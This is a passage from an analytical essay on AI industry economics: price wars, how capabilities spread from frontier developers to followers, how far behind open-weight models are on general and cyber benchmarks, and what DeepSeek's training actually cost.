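One reply is that price wars reduce the number of competitors, because companies that can't cover their fixed costs eventually leave and better-funded ones remain. There were signs of this in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google DeepMind made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important role in all three. Low prices today could therefore be followed by a market with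 fewer competitors, as happened with the digital platforms.

Price wars may mostly affect older levels of quality. Du finds almost no steady decline in the prices of flagship models, even as cheaper models' prices collapse. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Du classifies models partly by price and counts those that cost more than $5 per million tokens as flagships. A flagship whose price fell below that would tend to drop out of the group.

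Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, expects the market to split in a similar way. Matsuoka projects that the cost of a frontier training run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while the cost of matching the previous frontier with open-weight models and distillation will fall toward $5 million. A minority of customers would buy frontier models for difficult or high-stakes work, and cheap models would handle everything else. Matsuoka considers it plausible that 10 to 20 percent of tokens will sell at premium prices.

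Whether the leaders can earn enough from that minority depends on what happens to premium prices. Matsuoka describes a "sticky" case, in which contracts, legal requirements and switching costs keep premium prices up, and a "coupled" case, in which customers send most of their work to cheaper models, which pulls premium prices down too. By Matsuoka's figures, an $18 billion training run needs 300 million paying customers at $60 each, but only 30 million if the customers who really need a frontier model will pay $600. A leader could plausibly find 30 million such customers, but there may not be enough to support five leaders.

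## The case that capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Matsuoka's split market can exist only if followers keep reaching abilities that only the leaders used to have, so that cheap models can handle most tasks, while leaders keep finding new abilities that some customers will pay extra for. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that falling costs cause both.

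### Access and performance effects

In their model, cheaper hardware and better algorithms steadily lower the cost of reaching any given level of performance. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. By 2021, it cost $5. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. These declines work out to roughly 3.8-fold and 3.2-fold a year, close to the 3.92-fold that Gundlach and colleagues assume.

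Falling costs let more developers afford a given ability (the access effect). They also let developers, including the leader, get more ability from a given budget (the performance effect).

Suppose that a new ability, which Pilz and colleagues call Capability X, first appears in a model that cost $500 million to train. If the cost falls 3.92-fold a year and every developer keeps its budget constant, X spreads on this schedule:

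| Training budget | Time until the developer can reach Capability X |
|---|---|
| $500 million | None |
| $50 million | 1.7 years |
| $1 million | 4.5 years |
| $1,000 | 9.6 years |

The largest spender reaches each capability first because all developers are on the same curve and it is always furthest along. By the time the $50 million developer reaches Capability X, the leader's unchanged $500 million goes ten times as far as it used to, which is worth about 5 to 10 points on the ECI. The leader may have found a Capability Y by then, which the $50 million developer will need another 1.7 years to reach, so capabilities keep spreading while the lag stays the same.

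In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a leader's discovery and its spread the "critical period" and expect it to be short. The schedule above suggests that it is short for a well-funded company but close to a decade for an individual.

The developer that uses the most compute doesn't always reach a capability first. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. A small developer could reach a specialized ability like that before any frontier company tries to.

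The value of a lead depends on the task. Some abilities appear fairly abruptly as compute grows. A model that can't write coherent sentences can't power a chatbot, so the first developer past that threshold has little or no competition until another crosses it. Other tasks have a ceiling. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases gains little from a better model. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, its lead shrinks as followers improve.

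Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions. Leaders widen the gap by increasing their spending, keeping some algorithms secret and designing their own chips. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Other factors help capabilities spread. Customers can rent a leader's model, companies such as Meta have released their models' parameters, and a rival or a government might steal a leader's parameters. Pilz and colleagues' model has no estimated curves, so it can't show how these forces balance. It does show that capabilities can spread while the same companies stay ahead, so the falling price of last year's capabilities isn't enough to conclude that others are catching up.

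Pilz and colleagues suggest that if returns to compute diminish quickly enough, the effect may resemble a ceiling and the leaders' advantage will shrink, but they don't work out how quickly returns would have to diminish.

### Which gaps close

Fogelson and colleagues compare two developers that start with the same effective compute: a follower with a fixed budget and a leader that raises its spending every year. They consider measures of ability that vary smoothly with compute and never fall as compute increases. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers shrinks to zero in the long run, whatever the starting point and the two growth factors. They call it "mighty" if the gap lasts, either by growing forever or by settling at a constant above zero.

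Their simplest result is that every bounded measure is meek. A score that never falls as compute grows, and can't pass a ceiling, must approach some limit. Both developers' compute grows without end, so their scores approach the same limit and the gap between them shrinks to zero. The shrinking gap in loss is one case of this.

An unbounded measure is meek, meaning that the gap between leader and follower closes, only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. This is because the leader's growth is always the follower's growth raised to a fixed power. With Gundlach and colleagues' factors of 3.92 for the follower and 14 for the leader, the power is 1.93, so when the follower's effective compute has grown a thousandfold, the leader's has grown about 620,000-fold. The logarithm of the leader's growth is therefore 1.93 times the logarithm of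 the follower's, and taking a second logarithm turns that multiple into a difference of ln 1.93, or 0.66. A measure that rises in step with log log C ends up with a constant gap, and the gap also lasts if the measure rises faster.

This second result requires that the measure's rate of increase, relative to log log C, eventually either only rises or only falls. That excludes an ability that keeps improving in sudden jumps, where the leader might always have made a jump that the follower hasn't.

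The log log C boundary grows extremely slowly. Squaring a developer's compute adds only 0.69 to it, and squaring 10^26 FLOP, around the scale of the largest known training runs, gives 10^52. Any measure that grew more slowly than this would look flat in practice, so it is more useful to ask whether a measure has a ceiling. The ECI has none, and a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind on it every year.

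Fogelson and colleagues prove that the classification stays the same if both developers' compute grows as a power of time rather than exponentially, though gaps then take longer to close.

One pair of developers can illustrate both outcomes. With growth factors of 3.92 and 14, the lag formula gives a lag of 0.48t after t years, so the follower falls almost six months further behind each year.

| Year | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Gap in loss | Lag |
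|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13-fold | 0.18 | 1.0 years |
| 5 | 580-fold | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 110 billion-fold | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

By year 20, the gap in loss has almost closed, but the follower's new model is only as good as one the leader built nearly ten years earlier. The lag matters more than the gap in loss to anyone who would notice the difference between a new model and a ten-year-old one.

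The critical period also grows by about 11 months with each year of progress at the frontier. The follower matches the leader's year-1 abilities in year 1.9 and its year-5 abilities in year 9.7. Heim and Pilz's short critical period therefore holds for followers that raise their spending or obtain a leader's model some other way, but not for a developer on a fixed budget.

Developers' pretraining losses can also converge while their models' capabilities remain far apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which does not affect pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), still wants developers to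 adopt loss as a shared yardstick, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining creates. That may be a good reason to track loss within one company, but a follower could match a leader's loss and still have a capability score 22 points lower.

### The same ability on two scales

Many bounded measures have a close relative with no ceiling, and Fogelson and colleagues work through several pairs.

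The simplest example compares a benchmark score with its number of nines. A model that is right 99 percent of the time has two nines of reliability, and one that is right 99.9 percent has three. Suppose the follower is at 99 percent and the leader at 99.9, and some years later they are at 99.9 and 99.999. The gap in score has shrunk from 0.9 points to about 0.1, while the gap in nines has grown from one to two. Someone asking for recipes would not notice the difference between the later models, but a company processing a million invoices a day would have 1,000 mistakes to fix with the follower's model and ten with the leader's.

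The gap in nines of reliability may grow slowly, though. If errors fall at the same rate as loss does in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the leader in the worked example gains one extra nine over the follower about every 12 years.

Games provide a second pair of measures. Win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100 percent, but strength has no upper limit. One way to rate players is to imagine that each holds a number of lottery tickets equal to its strength, and that one ticket picked at random decides the winner. Suppose a human chess champion has one ticket, an engine on a cheap phone has 1,000, and an engine in a data center has 100,000. Ignoring draws, the phone beats the champion 99.9 percent of the time and the data center 99.999 percent, a difference too small to be worth paying for. But the data center beats the phone 99 percent of the time.

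Fogelson and colleagues cite experiments with Hex, Pentago and Connect Four in which playing strength rose as a power of training compute. They give chess as an example of completed convergence, since any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion. Gundlach and colleagues note that returns could diminish again as players approach perfect play.

The pair that matters most for AI at work is the error rate per step and the length of task. If a task has n independent steps and a model fails each one with probability ε, then the longest task it completes with probability q has about

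n = ln(1/q) / ε

steps. At a 50 percent success rate, a model that fails 1 percent of steps can manage 69 steps, and one that fails 0.1 percent can manage 693. The error rate can't fall below zero, so the gap in error rates closes. The length of task has no ceiling, so that gap keeps growing.

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within that interval. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Two models can look nearly identical to the first engineer and very different to the second.

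Their method can quantify this using METR's findings that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 and that a model's horizon at 50 percent success is about five times its horizon at 80 percent. Suppose the leader and the fixed-budget follower both start with a one-hour horizon, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of 14 while the follower's grows by a factor of 3.92.

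| Year | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Leader's success on four-hour tasks | Follower's success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 11 hours | 3.4 hours | 70% | 47% |
| 5 | 380 hours | 22 hours | 98% | 81% |
| 10 | 145,000 hours | 470 hours | 99.99% | 98% |

The gap on four-hour tasks peaks at 27 percentage points in about year three and falls below 2 by year ten. The engineer who checks every four hours might then switch to the cheaper model. The engineer who delegates could give the follower's model about three months of full-time work, or the leader's model 70 years. The last row is not a forecast, and Fogelson and colleagues call their own version of this calculation stylized.

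The engineer who checks is indifferent between the leader's model and the follower's only while tasks stay four hours long. In year ten, on a project that would take a person a full working year, the leader's model would succeed 98 percent of the time and the follower's 22 percent. Someone whose agent almost never fails at four-hour tasks has good reason to check less often and assign longer tasks, which favors the leaders. But plenty of work, such as translating a letter or answering a customer's question, doesn't get longer as models improve, and the ceiling should hold there.

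The same reasoning applies to safety tests. The share of tests in which a model misbehaves can't exceed 100 percent, but the harm from each incident could keep growing as models become more capable, so expected harm has no ceiling.

### How good the evidence on task length is

The claim that leaders keep a growing lead relies heavily on task length, so it matters whether task length rises as a power of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ mainly in size. A power law fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, with some leveling off at the top. Part of the leveling off disappeared when they adjusted for Meta training its larger Llama models on no more text than the smaller ones. Whitfill and colleagues imputed many of the time horizons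 from benchmark scores, and they don't regard the result as decisive.

The independent-steps explanation is less well supported than the power law itself. If errors per step fell at the same rate as loss, the leader's time horizon would grow about 1.5-fold a year. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold a year, and METR (2026) estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, which is nearly 7-fold a year. Most of the growth must therefore come from something other than lower pretraining loss, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate.

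Errors don't look independent either. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it were making random slips at each step, nearly every task would have mixed results. Much of the agent's limitation seems to come from things it can't do at all. The simple explanation for the curve's shape therefore fails, but the theorems still hold because they depend only on the shape itself.

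Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold lead in task length represents a smaller capability gap when both developers' systems can handle only short tasks, as was the case in the early years of METR's data.

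The two unbounded measures that best support a lasting lead, success on very long tasks and very high reliability, are also the hardest to observe. METR considers its time-horizon estimates unreliable above 16 hours. It doesn't report time horizons at 99 percent success, because that would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

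Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark figures are far too high for real work. The index score of the best model on September 1, 2026 converts to a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for tasks inside the company and 177 times Google's, which would put the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation beyond the range that METR trusts, but a ratio that large is hard to dismiss. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would imply. Task length on real work still has no ceiling, so the leaders would keep pulling ahead, but for some time by minutes or hours rather than months.

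Task length might eventually stop separating leaders from followers. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, observe that a sufficiently general AI would have an infinite time horizon, because it could complete any task that a person could, however long, but that this would not make it arbitrarily capable. Once a leader and a follower had both reached that point, the leader's advantage would have to be measured on some other scale.

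### Dates, rank and shared progress

The theorems describe a limit and give no dates. If developers start level on a bounded measure, the gap between them has to grow before it shrinks, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that leaders could pull ahead for a long time. Getting close to the limit may also take more money than anyone can spend. A leader that multiplies a $500 million budget by 3.57 every year would be spending more than $100 trillion a year within ten years, about the annual output of the world economy. Growth in spending has to slow well before then. Once it does, the lag eventually settles at a constant, as in Pilz and colleagues' model.

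The growth factors may not be steady in the meantime. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code for 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under a scaling law with steady growth, a leader's loss should fall by less each year. The gap in loss is probably widening quickly now if the cause is something only OpenAI has, but followers will get the same boost later if it is a method they will learn.

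It also matters whether a leader spends its money on training a model or on running it. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that playing strength in board games levels off as inference compute grows, and that METR's time horizons also show sharply diminishing returns to inference compute. A developer that only ran its models for longer would not gain a lasting lead, even on task length. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis in the group's earlier paper that inference compute can replace training compute one for one, since task length should then keep rising with either. They leave the combined effect of training and inference compute for future work.

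Neither kind of measure captures rewards that depend on rank. A government contract may go to whichever model performs best, however small the margin. Pilz and colleagues give trading, lawsuits and the competition for people's attention as other examples. Scoring close to the leader on a bounded measure doesn't help followers win these rewards, because the leader is still slightly ahead on any given date.

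The follower does worse in head-to-head contests with the leader. If, for illustration, strength in some contest rose in proportion to effective compute, the leader in the worked example would beat the fixed-budget follower 78 percent of the time after one year, 93 percent after two and 98 percent after three, even as both approached a perfect record against people. The theorem about bounded measures applies to contests against people, whose strength stays fixed, but not to contests between the two developers.

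Most customers, however, want only an answer that is good enough. On LM Arena in late 2024, users preferred the best model to the runner-up only about 55 percent of the time. When chance plays a part in who wins, a small lead earns only a slightly larger share of the reward. Rank is likely to matter most in finance, litigation, cyberattack and cyberdefense, and war, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

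Finally, both papers assume that everyone benefits from the same progress in hardware and algorithms, which leaders have an interest in preventing. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers." If a developer with a fixed budget gained only the 1.4-fold yearly improvement from cheaper hardware, its lag would grow by more than ten months a year instead of six. Its effective compute would take almost seven years to grow tenfold, compared with 20 months if it also had the leaders' algorithms.

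## How far behind the followers are

The best followers have done much better than a developer on a fixed budget would have. Most measurements since 2023 put them two to ten months behind the frontier, and much of that variation comes from differences in how the gap is measured.

Nearly all of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. But some followers don't publish their weights. According to Epoch AI, Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155 on the ECI in April 2026, about halfway between Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 (152) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (159). The lag of open-weight models can therefore overstate how far behind the closest follower is, while it understates the lag of small developers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer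 graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months and 7 ECI points since January 2023. The figures for January to May 2026 were four months and 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points.

To measure the lag, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and looks for the last date on which the frontier was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers refit the index many times on resampled benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as level with an old frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the refits. This rule is generous and gives a shorter lag when the scores are noisier. Requiring the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's raises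 the average lag from four months to six.

The gap in points also suggests that six months is the closer estimate. The frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap is almost seven months of progress.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, reported a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five fields and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI estimates a difficulty for every question and an ability for every model, much as the ECI does for whole benchmarks. By these estimates, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so if GPT-5.5 has an even chance, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time. DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of only two months.

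Two months later, Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then only two months old, and Opus 4.8.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest measurement, from December 3, 2026. It uses an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. The frontier score was 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from a US company, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

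### Cyber ability

Governments have paid particular attention to how well models can attack computer systems, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each exercise one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. In the other kind of test, the model has to break into a simulated network from start to finish. The main network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as a closed model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it came out.

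The longer lag on the longer task would be expected if long tasks separate leaders from followers better than short ones do. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, since it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

Other estimates of the cyber lag are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applied the ECI method to cyber benchmarks in October 2026 and found Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate a lag of 5.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

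| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general ability | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, general ability | June 2026 | 6 months |
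| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cyber | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

CAISI and Epoch AI disagree partly because they measure the lag from different dates. CAISI counts from the release of the closed model that the follower resembles, which for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the frontier was not clearly better than the follower. On the ECI, the frontier stayed close to GPT-5's level until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so by Epoch's rule a model equal to GPT-5 would be only about five months behind in April 2026.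 The choice of starting date can't explain the whole difference, because CAISI also gets roughly eight months when it compares the trend lines of the best US and Chinese models.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, although no closed model had contributed to the increase. A lag grows by a day every day until a better follower appears, so the release-day figures most companies quote are the smallest available.

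Whether developers can see the test in advance makes a bigger difference. A spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time from when a closed model first passed a threshold score to when an open-weight model did. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten on the eight private ones. One explanation is that open-weight developers train on public test questions, or keep adjusting their models until the public scores look good.

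On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bug reports, CAISI measured 74 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 81 percent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has kept private, they scored 44 and 78 percent. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public test, but OpenAI's own small model, GPT-5.4 mini, fell by a similar amount, from 73 to 41 percent. Unless OpenAI also tuned its model that way, the public test may be too easy to separate strong models from weaker ones.

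The private figure could also be too high. Private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts to keep the questions away from the developer, and a host can degrade a model without anyone noticing. Some private tests aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to questions from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which would make closed models look better. I would put the true lag on unseen tests at six to eight months rather than ten, but that is a judgment call.

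Averages over many skills hide large differences between them. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but 33 points below it on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Its successor, Kimi K3, reached the top tier of public rankings in July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed only 17 of the 32 steps of the UK network attack on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. Harmless skills can show long lags too. On a test of furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind.

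A single headline number also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that using one fixed set is a mistake because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Newer and harder tests leave more room for a gap. On the three mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's suite, GLM-5.2 and the best US models all score 95 percent or more, so a third of the suite can no longer show much of a gap.

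Finally, a score depends on how long the tester lets the model work. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimates that cyber time horizons double every 5.7 months, so the larger budget raised the result by as much as about ten months of progress would, which is more than the entire lag. A tester who gave two models different budgets could make a lag appear or disappear. ECI scores also depend on how long a model reasons. In the October 2025 data, Epoch AI scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138 without extended reasoning and 142 with it, a difference of more than half the average gap between open-weight and closed models.

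The government testers have handled this reasonably well. CAISI sets comparable token budgets for every model. AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and found that the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may slightly overestimate how far they lag.

### Models that the leaders have not released

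All of these figures compare released models, or at least models that outsiders could test, but leaders can hold a model back for months. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a lag measured from o3's release misses four months in which OpenAI already had the model.

A more recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but made available only to selected cyber defenders. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. CAISI recorded 57 percent for Mythos Preview, 41 for GPT-5.5, 38 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was about 20 points behind GPT-5.5, the best model available to the public, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview, the best model CAISI tested.

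In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This shows the ability spreading quickly, but not that GLM-5.3 is as good at it as Mythos Preview. Anthropic also must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it.

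If leaders always delayed releasing their models by the same amount of time, the true lag would be longer than the measured one by a constant amount, and the trend would be unaffected. The trend becomes misleading if the delay changes. For example, if leaders started keeping their best models private for longer, for safety or commercial advantage, the public frontier would advance more slowly and followers would appear to catch up without improving any faster. Followers have unreleased models too, but a company that gives its weights away to win users has less reason to delay release.

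### What a lag implies about compute

Run backwards, the lag formula turns a lag in years into k, the leader's advantage in effective compute, for a given yearly growth factor G:

k = G^lag

| Lag | k if G = 14 | k if G = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 4 months | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 6 months | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 8 months | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| 10 months | 9.0 | 17 |

With 14-fold annual growth, a four-month lag implies that the leader has 2.4 times the follower's effective compute, and an eight-month lag implies 5.8 times. Both are well below the difference in training compute, for which tenfold is a cautious figure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, though it calls that estimate speculative, while leading open-weight models from the same summer took 3 to 5 × 10^24, or 13 to 22 times less. By the formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute should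 be more than ten months behind.

Followers seem to get more ability out of each FLOP than the leaders do. For example, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, though it took about a seventh of the compute. Eight months of general algorithmic progress would account for a factor of 2 to 3.3 of that saving, leaving another factor of 2 to 3.4. As with Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4, the remainder could be due to a better recipe, training on stronger models' outputs, or a poor estimate of the leader's compute.

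The conversion is also less reliable than the table suggests. An 8-point gap on the ECI, at 5 to 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, implies that leaders have 6 to 40 times as much effective compute as followers, whereas the four-month lag implies 2.4 times as much. The estimates mostly agree if effective compute grows 30-fold a year, using Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress, and if the lag is seven months, which is what an 8-point gap represents at the frontier's current speed. Both methods then give a ratio of about 7, which is less than the ratio in raw compute but much closer to it than 2.4 is.

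Whether the ratio is 2.4 or 7, a follower might not catch up by multiplying its compute by that amount. Part of its efficiency may depend on learning from a developer ahead of it, and it would lose that advantage as it caught up.

### Whether the lag is changing

The followers' lag has grown by two measures and shrunk by a third. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

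The rise in Epoch AI's figure is too small to mean much. The first number is an average over almost three years, and the second covers five months. The index also changed between the two sets of data. The original Kimi K2's score rose from 135 to 141 and o3's from 144 to 147, and Kimi K2's rise is nearly as large as the gap being measured.

Extrapolating from a single index has already failed once. In June, Dborin (2026) noted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since summer 2024, and that a straight line through the data would reach zero on December 3. Dborin didn't put much trust in the line because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a different index from the same company.

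Figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) can be used to make a similar forecast. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimates from METR's data that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, which puts open models about 4.4 months behind. It also estimates that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR itself estimates that the frontier doubles every 131 days, or 4.3 months, and at that rate catching up would take almost three years. The forecast depends so heavily on the closed-model rate that I wouldn't plan around either date.

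Raschka's figures for individual models show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when Meta released it in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. These figures understate the typical gap because they cover strong models on the day of release, but that is true in every year.

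The most reasonable reading is that the best open-weight developers have stayed a steady several months behind the leaders. A developer with a fixed budget would have fallen about 13 months further behind between the releases of Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3.1 Pro. So the best open-weight developers must have increased their effective compute about as fast as the leaders did, by spending more, learning faster or borrowing from the leaders' models.

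The lag is steady for the followers as a group, but the group's members change. The flagship models that Raschka tracks came from Meta in 2024, DeepSeek in early 2025 and Moonshot in 2026. The group's lag can stay the same while individual developers fall further behind, as long as others take their place.

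## Four followers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI and Meta

The four followers have had very different amounts of compute. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with little, so its record helps show whether a follower needs as much compute as the leaders. xAI and Meta trailed despite having a great deal, which helps show whether compute is enough. Moonshot is harder to place because it hasn't disclosed how much compute it used for its best model.

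### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 with open weights on January 20, 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1-preview. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) rates R1 about level with o1. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. R1 was far cheaper to use, which Epoch AI, like Du, attributes mostly to OpenAI's markup.

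Many people concluded that DeepSeek had built R1 for under $6 million. That figure covers the pretraining of V3, the model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 55 days. That is about 2.7 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so the run took about

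6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI found the figure plausible, and even a little high, since the chips ran at only about 23 percent of their peak speed. Some people had thought it was too low to be true.

The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost extra. Epoch AI estimated it at $1 million, and DeepSeek later reported $294,000 on 512 chips, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. Neither sum adds much to the total. More importantly, the total leaves out salaries, overhead and experiments, and experiments take up most of the compute at AI companies. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi likens ignoring these to comparing what DeepSeek spent on apples with what OpenAI spent on food.

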